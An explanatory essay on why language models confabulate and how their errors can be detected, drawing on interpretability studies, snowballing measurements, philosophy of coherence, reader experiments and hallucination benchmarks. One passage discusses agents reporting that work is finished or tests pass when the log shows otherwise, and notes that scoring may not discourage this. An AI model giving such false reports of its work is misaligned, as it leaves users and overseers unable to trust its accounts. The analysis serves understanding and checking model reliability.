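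An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala cannot represent this problem because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, it does not define truth separately from the training documents. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. A mistake in Wikipedia would therefore count as a fact, and a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

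Training text also goes out of date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* lists outdated information, errors and biases among the things a model picks up, and notes that the training data end at a fixed cutoff. A claim about who runs a company may have been true in every training document but be false by the time someone asks. The framework also warns that training a model to be helpful inclines it to agree with its users, which can also lead it to make false claims.

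Copied falsehoods are particularly hard to find because a model that saw the same false answer many times in training tends to repeat it consistently. Other models may repeat it too if they learned from the same pages, and even a web search may lead back to the text that caused the error. An effective check therefore has to use a source with a separate origin, such as the birth register rather than another biography when checking a birth date.

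### Familiar names

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

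A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, and researchers can often match a direction to a recognisable property. For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. The directions that best separated the two worked across all four types of entity and lay in the middle layers. One that signalled unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", slightly altered names of a famous player and a famous film.

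A direction might merely accompany ignorance without affecting the answer. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues intervened, as Hacking's microscopists did. They added a multiple of the direction to the model's numbers and watched what happened to 100 questions about unknown entities:

new numbers = old numbers + α × direction

Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question, and removing it from the model's weights made the model decline far fewer than usual. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could cause a confabulation. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the "known" direction added it invented an answer. The "unknown" direction also reduced how much the model's attention heads attended to the name. These heads are the components that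 move facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer.

The interventions were about twice the size of the model's own signal and could have produced artifacts themselves, so Ferrando and colleagues repeated them with ten random directions for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and they may not carry over to models many times that size. Still, the result qualifies Rathkopf's claim that nobody can trace a hallucination to an operation inside the model. Researchers can partly trace the model's decision to answer, but not the particular wrong answer that follows.

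Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work described a similar arrangement in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch off this refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was enough to switch off the refusal, although the model apparently lacked information about his publications.

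Invented names test only part of this mechanism. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models classified the non-existent species anyway in 33.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. The best models evidently decline when a name is unfamiliar. A model that passes this test could still fail in the more dangerous case, where a famous name is combined with an obscure fact.

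### Early errors that later sentences build on

A model generates each token from all the tokens before it, including its own mistakes. If it has wrongly written that a chemist studied in Vienna, it becomes more likely to name a Viennese supervisor than the real one from Leeds. Researchers call this snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how it changes with model size.

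Chakrabarti had models from the open Qwen3 family write long answers on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search then divided each answer into claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported. To reduce the influence of hard topics, he used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. He compared how often an unsupported claim followed a supported one with how often it followed another unsupported one.

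| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

An unsupported claim raises the chance of another by about 20 percentage points in every model except the smallest. The ratio rises with model size because the starting rate falls, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster is too strong. The share of supported claims on these topics also rises, from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The paper calls the bigger models less reliable, which is misleading for a reader who wants to know how many claims are wrong.

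The table doesn't prove that one error causes the next, either. A biography may cover a famous career and an obscure childhood, and the claims about the childhood may all be wrong because the model knows little about it. Chakrabarti's intervention is better evidence of causation. He used a larger model to detect risky word choices and made the smaller model less likely to pick words on which the two disagreed unusually, while holding their average disagreement constant. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% in six models. When he intervened only on the words between one unsupported claim and the next, he still prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. The larger model's knowledge could account for some of the improvement, although holding the average constant was meant to prevent that.

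The study is a preprint by a single author. No person checked the labels that Claude assigned, and the models tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones and ran without their reasoning mode. Still, the results suggest looking for a sign of confabulation at the first unsupported claim, where the model's uncertainty about its next token jumps. It falls by half within a single token, so the errors that follow can show as little uncertainty as true statements.

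### Random sampling

Sometimes a model assigns the highest probability to the right answer, but the program picks another one by chance. Developers control how likely this is with a setting called temperature. The program raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the Sotorasib example, the probabilities are 70% and 30% at temperature 1, and 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the more likely token approaches 100%.

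Small risks add up in long answers. If an answer contains 20 details and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Lowering the temperature removes this cause but not the others. Chakrabarti repeated the snowballing measurement at temperature zero on 32 prompts, and unsupported claims were still 1.4 to 2.1 times as likely after another unsupported claim. A model that has not learned a chemist's birthday will also still guess at temperature zero, but it will normally guess the same date every time, which hides the most useful sign of the error, disagreement between repeated answers.

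### Retrieved pages and agents' reports

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The program pastes text from the search results into the prompt, and the model uses it to write its answer. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. But it also introduces new sources of error. The page may be out of date or about someone else with the same name, or the model may take a number from the wrong row of a table. Comparing the answer with the page catches a misreading, but not a mistake that the model copied faithfully from the page.

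A search can also find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that when that happens, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Readers may then trust the guess because the model searched, even though the search contributed nothing to it.

An agent is a program that lets a model use tools in a loop, for instance to edit files and run code, and then has it report on the work. The model writes this report like any other text. Nothing in the loop forces the sentence "all tests pass" to agree with the record of what ran, and people often end such reports with a cheerful summary. Scoring may not discourage false reports. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, checks whether the repaired code passes its tests, so an agent that admits failure gets the same score, zero, as one that falsely reports success. This reasoning from how agents work and are scored doesn't show how often they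 make false reports. The reports can usually be checked against a log that the tools leave and the model did not write.

### Which causes leave a sign

These causes often act together. In the case of Kalai's birthday, the training text probably contained too little about the date, scoring may have favoured guessing over admitting ignorance, and sampling presumably picked a different date each time. Ruling out one cause therefore doesn't show that a claim is true. If someone sets the temperature to zero and gets 3 July ten times, the answers agree because random sampling has been removed, which isn't evidence that the date is correct.

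Errors that come from copied falsehoods or outdated training text leave no sign in the output, even if someone asks the question many times. An error prompted by a familiar name reads like real knowledge, and a miscount looks like a correct count. Errors from missing facts or random sampling can't be seen in a single answer, but they often show up as disagreement between several answers. Detecting the other errors requires information from outside the answer.

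| Cause | Sign in the output | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact rare or absent in the training text | None in one answer; repeated answers often disagree | Repeat the question in new conversations, then look the fact up |
| Task that suits the model badly, such as counting letters | None | Count with an ordinary program, or have the model work step by step |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Suspicious precision, such as an exact date for an obscure person | State a penalty for wrong answers and see whether the model withdraws the claim |
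| Falsehood copied from the training text | None, even on repetition | Consult a source with a separate origin |
| Outdated training text | None, unless the answer gives a date | Consult a current source |
| Familiar name | None; the answer reads like real knowledge | Ask for obscure facts about famous names where the answer is known; with access to the model's weights, alter the "known" direction |
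| Early error | Several false claims in a row | Ask about each later claim separately, in a new conversation |
| Random sampling | None in one answer; repeated answers disagree | Repeat the question, or lower the temperature |
| Stale page | An old date on the page, if it has one | Look for a newer source |
| Misread page | A mismatch between the answer and the page | Open the page and compare |
| Agent's false report | A claim of finished work without a matching entry in the log | Read the log and run the work again |

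## Arguments from theory: why fluent and coherent text proves little

Many confabulations contain no sign that they are invented. True answers might still have a pattern that invented ones would lack, and experimenters sometimes argue this way about their results. Franklin allows a result to count as evidence for its own validity if no plausible malfunction would have produced its pattern.

His main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Galileo's telescope. It could easily have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that seemed to undergo eclipses and obeyed Kepler's third law. Under this law, the cube of a body's distance from the centre of its orbit divided by the square of its period is the same for all bodies circling that centre. Modern values for the four moons Galileo saw fit the law closely.

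| Moon | Distance R (in Jupiter radii) | Period T (in days) | R³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 5.9 | 1.77 | 66 |
| Europa | 9.4 | 3.55 | 66 |
| Ganymede | 15.0 | 7.15 | 66 |
| Callisto | 26.3 | 16.69 | 65 |

Suppose a flawed lens could give a spurious spot any period, and one period in 20 would be close enough to Kepler's third law to pass. One moon fixes the constant, so only the other three can fail, and all three would pass by luck once in 8,000 cases. Real moons always pass, so the likelihood ratio is about 8,000 in their favor. Kepler published the law in 1619, nine years after Galileo's first sightings, so this argument wasn't available in 1610, but the lenses and the log couldn't have been adjusted to fit the law either.

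### Why the argument fails for most model text

The moons in a planetarium show also obey Kepler's third law, but that isn't evidence that they are real, because the manufacturer built the law into the projector.

A language model can produce fluent, coherent text about things that don't exist. Training adjusts the model until its text has the regularities of the text it learned from, much of which people wrote about real things. So when the model invents a chemist, it gives her a doctorate in her twenties from a real university and papers in chemistry journals, all without using any facts about her. If 99% of a model's true claims read smoothly and 98% of its confabulations do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, and smooth wording raises confidence in a claim only from 80% to 80.2%.

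Signs of careful judgement are also weak evidence that a claim is true. A person who writes that the evidence is mixed has usually looked at some evidence, but a model can write the same words without having done so. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compared model text with text by human experts and non-experts, counting expressions of caution that it classed as performed rather than genuine. Their density was 0.114 in the model text, about twice that in either human group (0.057 and 0.058). *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) lists definitions, counterarguments and qualifications among the features of finished reasoning that models reproduce.

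Physicists who worked with bubble chambers sometimes accepted a result because of one exceptionally clear photograph, which the historian Peter Galison calls a "golden event". Such photographs were persuasive partly because they were hard to get by accident, but a language model can write an equally clear account of almost anything on request.

### Statements that support one another

The sentences in a long answer also support one another. If the answer says that a chemist studied in Vienna, had a Viennese supervisor and wrote her thesis there, each detail makes the others more believable. Philosophers have studied this kind of support since C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". There are so many possible false stories that two independent witnesses would rarely tell the same one. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985, claiming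 that agreement could establish a story even if no witness had any credibility alone.

BonJour was wrong, at least in the usual probabilistic model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches the proof, which is short when written in odds. Let A be the story, and let E1 and E2 be the two witnesses' reports of it. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E1 | A)/P(E1 | not A) × P(E2 | A, E1)/P(E2 | not A, E1)

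If the witnesses are independent, E1 drops out of the last fraction. If neither witness has any credibility, each is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, so both fractions are 1 and the odds don't change. If the second witness repeats whatever the first said, the last fraction is 1 however credible the first witness is. Agreement therefore raises the probability only if each source has some credibility and the sources are at least partly independent. Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* describes an emerging consensus around these two conditions.

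Sentences from one generation fail the independence condition, because the model writes each one as a continuation of those before it. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of naming Vienna if the chemist studied there and a 10% chance if she didn't. Each independent source that names Vienna then multiplies the odds that she studied there by 6. A model's first sentence naming Vienna might also multiply the odds by 6. But once "Vienna" is in the text, the next sentence will probably agree with it whether or not she studied there, say with a 95% chance if she did and 90% if she didn't. Each further sentence that agrees then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

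| Statements that agree on Vienna | From independent sources | From one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 63% |

Early errors that later sentences build on are the same dependence seen from the other side.

A model can also supply whatever detail its story needs. In a philosophers' example, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly, which looks like a conflict until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding such a claim makes a set more coherent but less likely to be entirely true, because there is one more claim that could be false. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this ignores the reports themselves. When separate people make the three reports, the larger set can be more probable. The reply doesn't help when a single model writes "bird" and "can't fly" and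 then adds the penguin, which makes its story more coherent but leaves three claims that could be false instead of two.

Even with independent sources, coherence is an unreliable guide to which of two accounts is more probable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compared two sets of three claims, each set with a 5% prior chance of being entirely true. If each source's report has a likelihood ratio of 10, the first set ends up with a probability of 61% and the second with 65%. If the ratio is only 2, the order reverses, with 17% for the first and 15% for the second. So whichever set someone ranks as more coherent, it is the less probable one at some level of source reliability. This rules out a coherence measure that always works, but coherence could still be a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy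 mentions, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one.

Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind these proofs. Michael Huemer, who published the first argument against BonJour in 1997, later decided that it was mistaken. In his Fake Nous blog post *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he objects to the argument's assumption that the witnesses are independent once the facts are given. He prefers a weaker condition, that the second witness is more likely to agree with the first if the story is true than if it is false. This may save BonJour's argument about witnesses, but it does little to show that a model's coherent sentences are true, because a model continuing from "Vienna" will write much the same thing whether or not the chemist ever went there.

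Incoherence is more informative than coherence, because if an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its claims is false. According to Rathkopf, generative models often capture local patterns better than long-range ones, which makes their output "locally plausible yet globally flawed". If so, a reader looking for contradictions should compare distant parts of a long answer, such as a date in the first paragraph with an age in the last.

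### Constraints that an invention rarely meets

Franklin's argument does work for some model output. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm the answer. It doesn't matter how the model arrived at them, because a wrong answer would fail the check. Formal proof checkers extend this to much longer arguments. Most claims can't be checked this conclusively, but some must satisfy a constraint that a made-up claim would rarely meet by luck.

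- **Identifiers.** The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the other twelve. A made-up number has a one-in-ten chance of getting it right, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 10. Looking the number up in a catalogue is a much stronger test, since an invented number would rarely lead to the very book that the model named. A match shows that the book exists, though it may not support the model's claim.
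- **Totals.** If a model invents five figures and, separately, a three-digit total, the total will be right about once in a thousand times. But a model that can add will produce a correct total for five invented figures, like the projector with its built-in law. The test is only strong if the figures must match a total that the model neither knew nor calculated, for instance one in an unpublished ledger.
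- **Predictions.** Suppose a model predicts the melting point of a new compound, and plausible values span 200 degrees. A guess would land within two degrees of the measured value about 2% of the time, so a hit has a likelihood ratio of up to 50. But someone who tests 100 guesses should expect two hits by luck. A hit also doesn't show that the model's explanation is right, as Galileo's successful prediction about Saturn illustrates.

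Passing a test is good evidence that a model's claim is true to the extent that a made-up claim would fail it. Developers can therefore weaken a test by training models to pass it. For example, the last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the other digits, so a model that learned the calculation could invent ISBNs that always pass the check.

### Agreement with a well-supported theory

Physicists also trust results that match an independently supported theory. The events that revealed the W particle matched the theory's prediction of its mass. Each event also contained, as predicted, an electron with high momentum across the beam and no jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. According to Franklin, a background effect was very unlikely to imitate all these features.

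A language model's training data usually includes the theory, so a claim that agrees with a textbook may only be repeating it. Rathkopf suggests that theory is better used to filter out errors that a model is known to make. His first case is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules they bind. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, and the program sometimes wrongly predicts a neat, compact one for them.

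To prevent this, its developers first added training examples from an older model that draws such stretches as loose loops, which greatly reduced the inventions without eliminating them. The program also generates many candidate structures and ranks them, penalising those in which atoms from different chains overlap extensively and favouring those that expose more of the protein to the surrounding liquid, as shapeless stretches tend to do. A separate part of the network estimates the error around each atom, and the developers tested these estimates on proteins outside the training data. The check for overlapping atoms is informative because the part of the program that generates structures often fails it. Language models rarely fail to write smooth prose, so smoothness is little evidence that their claims are true.

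Rathkopf's second case is SEEDS, a weather model that takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically 512 in all. Physics ties the temperature of a layer of air to the way pressure changes across it. A generated map could contain temperatures and pressures that are each plausible but impossible together. The developers checked some individual maps but could not rule this out. They relied on the size of the collection, in which one bad map has little influence, and compared the resulting probabilities with past weather that was not in the model's training data. The collection's size protects a forecast only if the bad maps are uncommon and don't share an error.

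Rathkopf argues that filters make the whole process more reliable by removing errors, even if they never confirm anything. He is right, since a larger share of what remains is then correct.

He accepts that the strategy needs a mature science. Biography has nothing like the rule against overlapping atoms. A chemist can't earn her doctorate before she is born, but that rules out very few of the dates a model might invent. In a young field the theory may be wrong, and filtering claims by it can then remove true ones. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron once they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value that contradicted the theory.

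### Whether readers can tell

Readers might notice differences between true and invented answers that these arguments miss. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the first experiments, 122 of them each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

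The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher estimate than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which the readers couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. If the estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a reader with a score of 0.59 could accept about 56% of the right answers along with 44% of the wrong ones. This likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise confidence in an accepted answer from 80% to 84%.

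The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in tone and length. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the reasons were long, short or missing. Readers believed an answer more when the tone was confident and when the explanation was long, but length didn't help them judge which answers were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

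Most of these readers lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. Experts would presumably do better on their own subject. The models are also old, but newer models' better writing wouldn't obviously make errors easier to spot.

Readers can do worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an answer without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, and they don't expect people to agree more with wrong answers in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also used questions people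 do badly on. It predicted that true claims would have a larger effect than false ones on its 120 participants, but found no significant difference (p = 0.22).

People may overestimate their ability to spot hallucinations because they only know about the ones they caught. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Someone who relies on that sign will miss well-written hallucinations and never learn how many they missed.

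Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that was sometimes deliberately wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who opened the chat in the first study followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. They were only about 1.1 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice, so their acceptance was weak evidence that the advice was correct. Participants got about 46% of the problems right without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong.

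Access to a chatbot can also stop people from admitting ignorance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study with Step 3.5 Flash, a model that usually got the questions wrong. Without it, participants admitted they didn't know 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. Access to the model cut these figures to 3% and 9%, and paying people for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%. The researchers chose a bad model on purpose, so that nobody could explain the result as sensible reliance on a good tool. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the effect of better models.

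### The "epistemia" thesis

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "epistemia", which they take from earlier work, for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so people feel they know something without having judged it. The paper compares human judgement with text generation in seven respects: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. It concludes that a model distinguishes only between more and less likely continuations, never between true and false ones. It also claims that epistemia persists when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

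The experiments on readers support the worry that plausible wording misleads people, but two of the paper's stronger claims are hard to accept. One is that models "lack metacognition entirely", so that "I'm not sure" is only a phrase they produce. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues took from the models separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers did. Ferrando and colleagues also found internal signals for unfamiliar names that affect whether a model declines to answer. Even if these probabilities and signals don't count as metacognition, they carry information about which answers are wrong.

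The claim that error rates don't matter is also doubtful. A passenger who looks up a train in a timetable doesn't evaluate evidence either, and this is harmless as long as the timetable is accurate. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Gideon Nave distinguishes someone who uses a calculator, handing over one task but staying in charge of the reasoning, from someone who "surrenders" by adopting a machine's decision without noticing that they have handed it over. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could fairly reply that the railway checked its timetable before printing it, while nobody checked the chatbot's answer. But that reply moves the problem from the model to the missing checks around it. *Beyond Epistemia* also places the problem there, in the separation of generated text from the practices people use to interpret and verify claims.

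Readers rated answers as considerably less likely to be right when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose tone matched the model's internal confidence, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the default explanations. This was a simulation from existing responses, so it does not show that a deployed chatbot would have the same effect. It does suggest that readers had difficulty partly because the explanations left out information contained in the model's own probabilities.

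## Tests on questions with known answers

Readers who can't judge an answer by its wording can still measure how often a model is right on questions whose answers they know. Physicists similarly calibrate a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength, on the Balmer series of hydrogen, whose four brightest visible lines lie at 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres. If the lines are missing or scattered, the physicists have good reason to doubt the instrument's other readings.

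Experimenters can also look for an artifact they know should be present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work from 1949 in which experimenters couldn't always prepare a pure sample of an organic substance, so they sometimes mixed it into an oil paste or dissolved it. When they saw the oil's known spectrum on top of the substance's, this gave them confidence in the spectrometer's other measurements.

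For a language model, questions with settled answers serve as the hydrogen lamp. The closest equivalent to the oil is a question with no answer, such as one about a chemist who never existed. Chemists run a similar check, called a blank, in which they carry out the whole procedure without the sample, so whatever shows up must come from the solvent or the instrument. Likewise, whatever a model writes about an invented chemist comes from the model. But chemists can subtract the solvent's lines from later spectra because those lines are the same every time, whereas a model invents something different for every name. Unanswerable questions can therefore show how often a model makes things up, but they can't be used to correct its other answers.

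### Right, wrong and declined answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing company launched in October 2026, measures both how many facts a model gets right and how often it makes them up. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure. Each model answers 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, without any tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares the answers with a key and marks each one correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company reports three figures:

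- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions that the model didn't get right
- net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including any it left unanswered, not among all its answers. If two models are each wrong on 10% of the questions, the rate is 50% for one that gets 80% right and 12.5% for one that gets 20% right.

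Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. One can calculate the rest of this table from the published figures, to within a point because of rounding.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partial | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
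| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |

The model that gets the most questions right also gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. When a model answers a question like these, the odds that the answer is right are about 3 to 1 for Fable and 13 to 1 for Carbon.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. If the harm is less than about half the benefit, as in a pub quiz, Fable is better. Carbon is better for a pharmacist looking up doses.

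A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself either, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters and presumably declined nearly every question.

Comparing accuracy alone can also make a new model look more reliable than it is. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

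### Questions that a model should decline

Most factual benchmarks ask about things that somebody knows. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, published in September, tested models mainly on questions they should decline. They used 3,000 questions, 750 of each of four types:

- invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works;
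- events that happened after the model's training data ended;
- obscure facts, which are true and documented but rarely mentioned;
- missing values, where the model receives a made-up document, such as a medical or financial one, in which "[REDACTED]" replaces the value that the question asks for.

In August 2026 they put the questions to 14 models with web search switched off. They accepted only answers that a model gave without first writing out its reasoning, which excluded several newer models. A set of fixed rules then sorted the responses into declined, hedged, right and wrong. These are the results for five of the models, calculated from the published scores:

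| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 16% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 32% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9% | 63% | 28% |

GPT-4o gave the most right answers of all 14 models and was wrong on half the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the fewest right answers and the fewest wrong ones. A right answer was possible only on the questions about obscure facts and later events. The models got about 5% of the later events right, presumably by lucky guesses, since they couldn't have read about those events if their cutoff dates are correct.

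Şenol and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. For answers given without hedging, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and at least 37 points for every other model, so asking these models how sure they were would have been little help to a user.

### What a blank says about a real answer

Models differed most on the invented entities. The published scores imply that the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, declined or hedged on at least 91% of them and the worst on at most 14%. A description from the worst model is therefore almost no evidence that the entity exists. Even if that model described every real entity it was asked about, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.86, or about 1.2.

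But declining to describe invented entities is good only if the model also answers questions about real ones. A model that declined every question about an unfamiliar name would get a perfect score on the invented entities and be useless for research on obscure people. Şenol and colleagues had no matching set of real entities to rule this out. Testers can avoid the problem by mixing invented names with real names of similar obscurity. If the model describes 9 of 10 real chemists and 3 of 10 invented ones, then its describing a chemist is evidence that she exists, with a likelihood ratio of 3, though the details may still be wrong.

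For missing values, the researchers did run such a comparison, by putting the value back into 259 of the documents. The models gave the correct value 99.2% of the time when it was present and declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when it was missing, so they weren't simply refusing to answer. On these figures, a model was about 29 times as likely to supply a value when the document contained one as when it didn't.

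That ratio is probably too favourable. The 259 documents seem to have been easier than the rest. Judging from the scores for all 750, the models supplied a missing value at least 9.5% of the time, which would lower the ratio to about 10. The word "[REDACTED]" also signals that something is missing. A real contract with no delivery date has no such hint, so models may well invent dates for it more often.

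A model that does well on one kind of unanswerable question may also do badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on invented entities but eleventh on missing values, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities and first on missing values. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.14, compared with 0.95 between invented entities and later events. With so few models, the −0.14 is very uncertain (95% interval −0.55 to 0.31), so it doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated. Even so, a law firm can't assume that a chatbot will read contracts reliably just because it doesn't invent court cases.

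The sorting rules produced artifacts of their own. Two people independently labelled 560 of the responses and agreed closely (kappa 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The rules agreed much less with the final human labels (0.41). On average they understated how often models declined or hedged by 14 percentage points, but by less for the Claude models. The rules therefore account for part of Claude's lead, though probably not all of it, since the four Claude models also took the top four places under the human labels. The rules were better at separating declined or hedged answers from the rest (0.67), so large gaps between models are more trustworthy than exact percentages.

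### What 20 right answers show

Anyone with access to a chatbot can run a small version of these tests. Suppose a user checks 20 of its answers and all 20 are right. If the chatbot has an error rate of p and its errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. The chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce 20 right answers out of 20 less than one time in 20. Ruling out smaller error rates takes many more questions.

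| Answers checked, all right | Highest error rate left open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single wrong answer among 20 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 14% to about 22%. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of whether a chatbot is good or excellent. A chatbot with a 1% error rate has an 82% chance of answering all 20 correctly, and one with a 5% error rate has a 36% chance, a likelihood ratio of only 2.3.

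The calculation applies only to questions drawn from the same population as the 20. Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of famous court cases and 40% of obscure ones. A lawyer who tests it on 20 famous cases will probably see no errors, but would be wrong to trust it on obscure ones. People tend to test with famous cases because they know the answers without looking them up.

Checking a sample of claims from the work itself is safer than asking the model about familiar facts. Someone with a report containing 400 claims could number them, pick 20 at random and look each one up. This takes more work, but the result applies to the report. The 20 claims should come from separately generated answers where possible, because an early error makes later ones in the same answer more likely. Twenty claims from one biography may amount to only two or three independent tests. The result also no longer applies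 once the developer replaces the model.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Users rarely know the answers to a random sample of the questions that matter most to them, so they have to reason from known cases to unknown ones, as physicists do when they turn a spectrometer from hydrogen to a new substance. A physicist who has checked a spectrometer at 434 and 486 nanometres can also trust it at 450, because its response changes smoothly with wavelength. Facts have no such order, so a model that is right about two chemists' birthdays may be wrong about a third's, and there is no theory for deciding which chemists lie between the other two. The sociologist Harry Collins objected even to calibration in physics, arguing that the test signal may differ from the one the experimenters are looking for.

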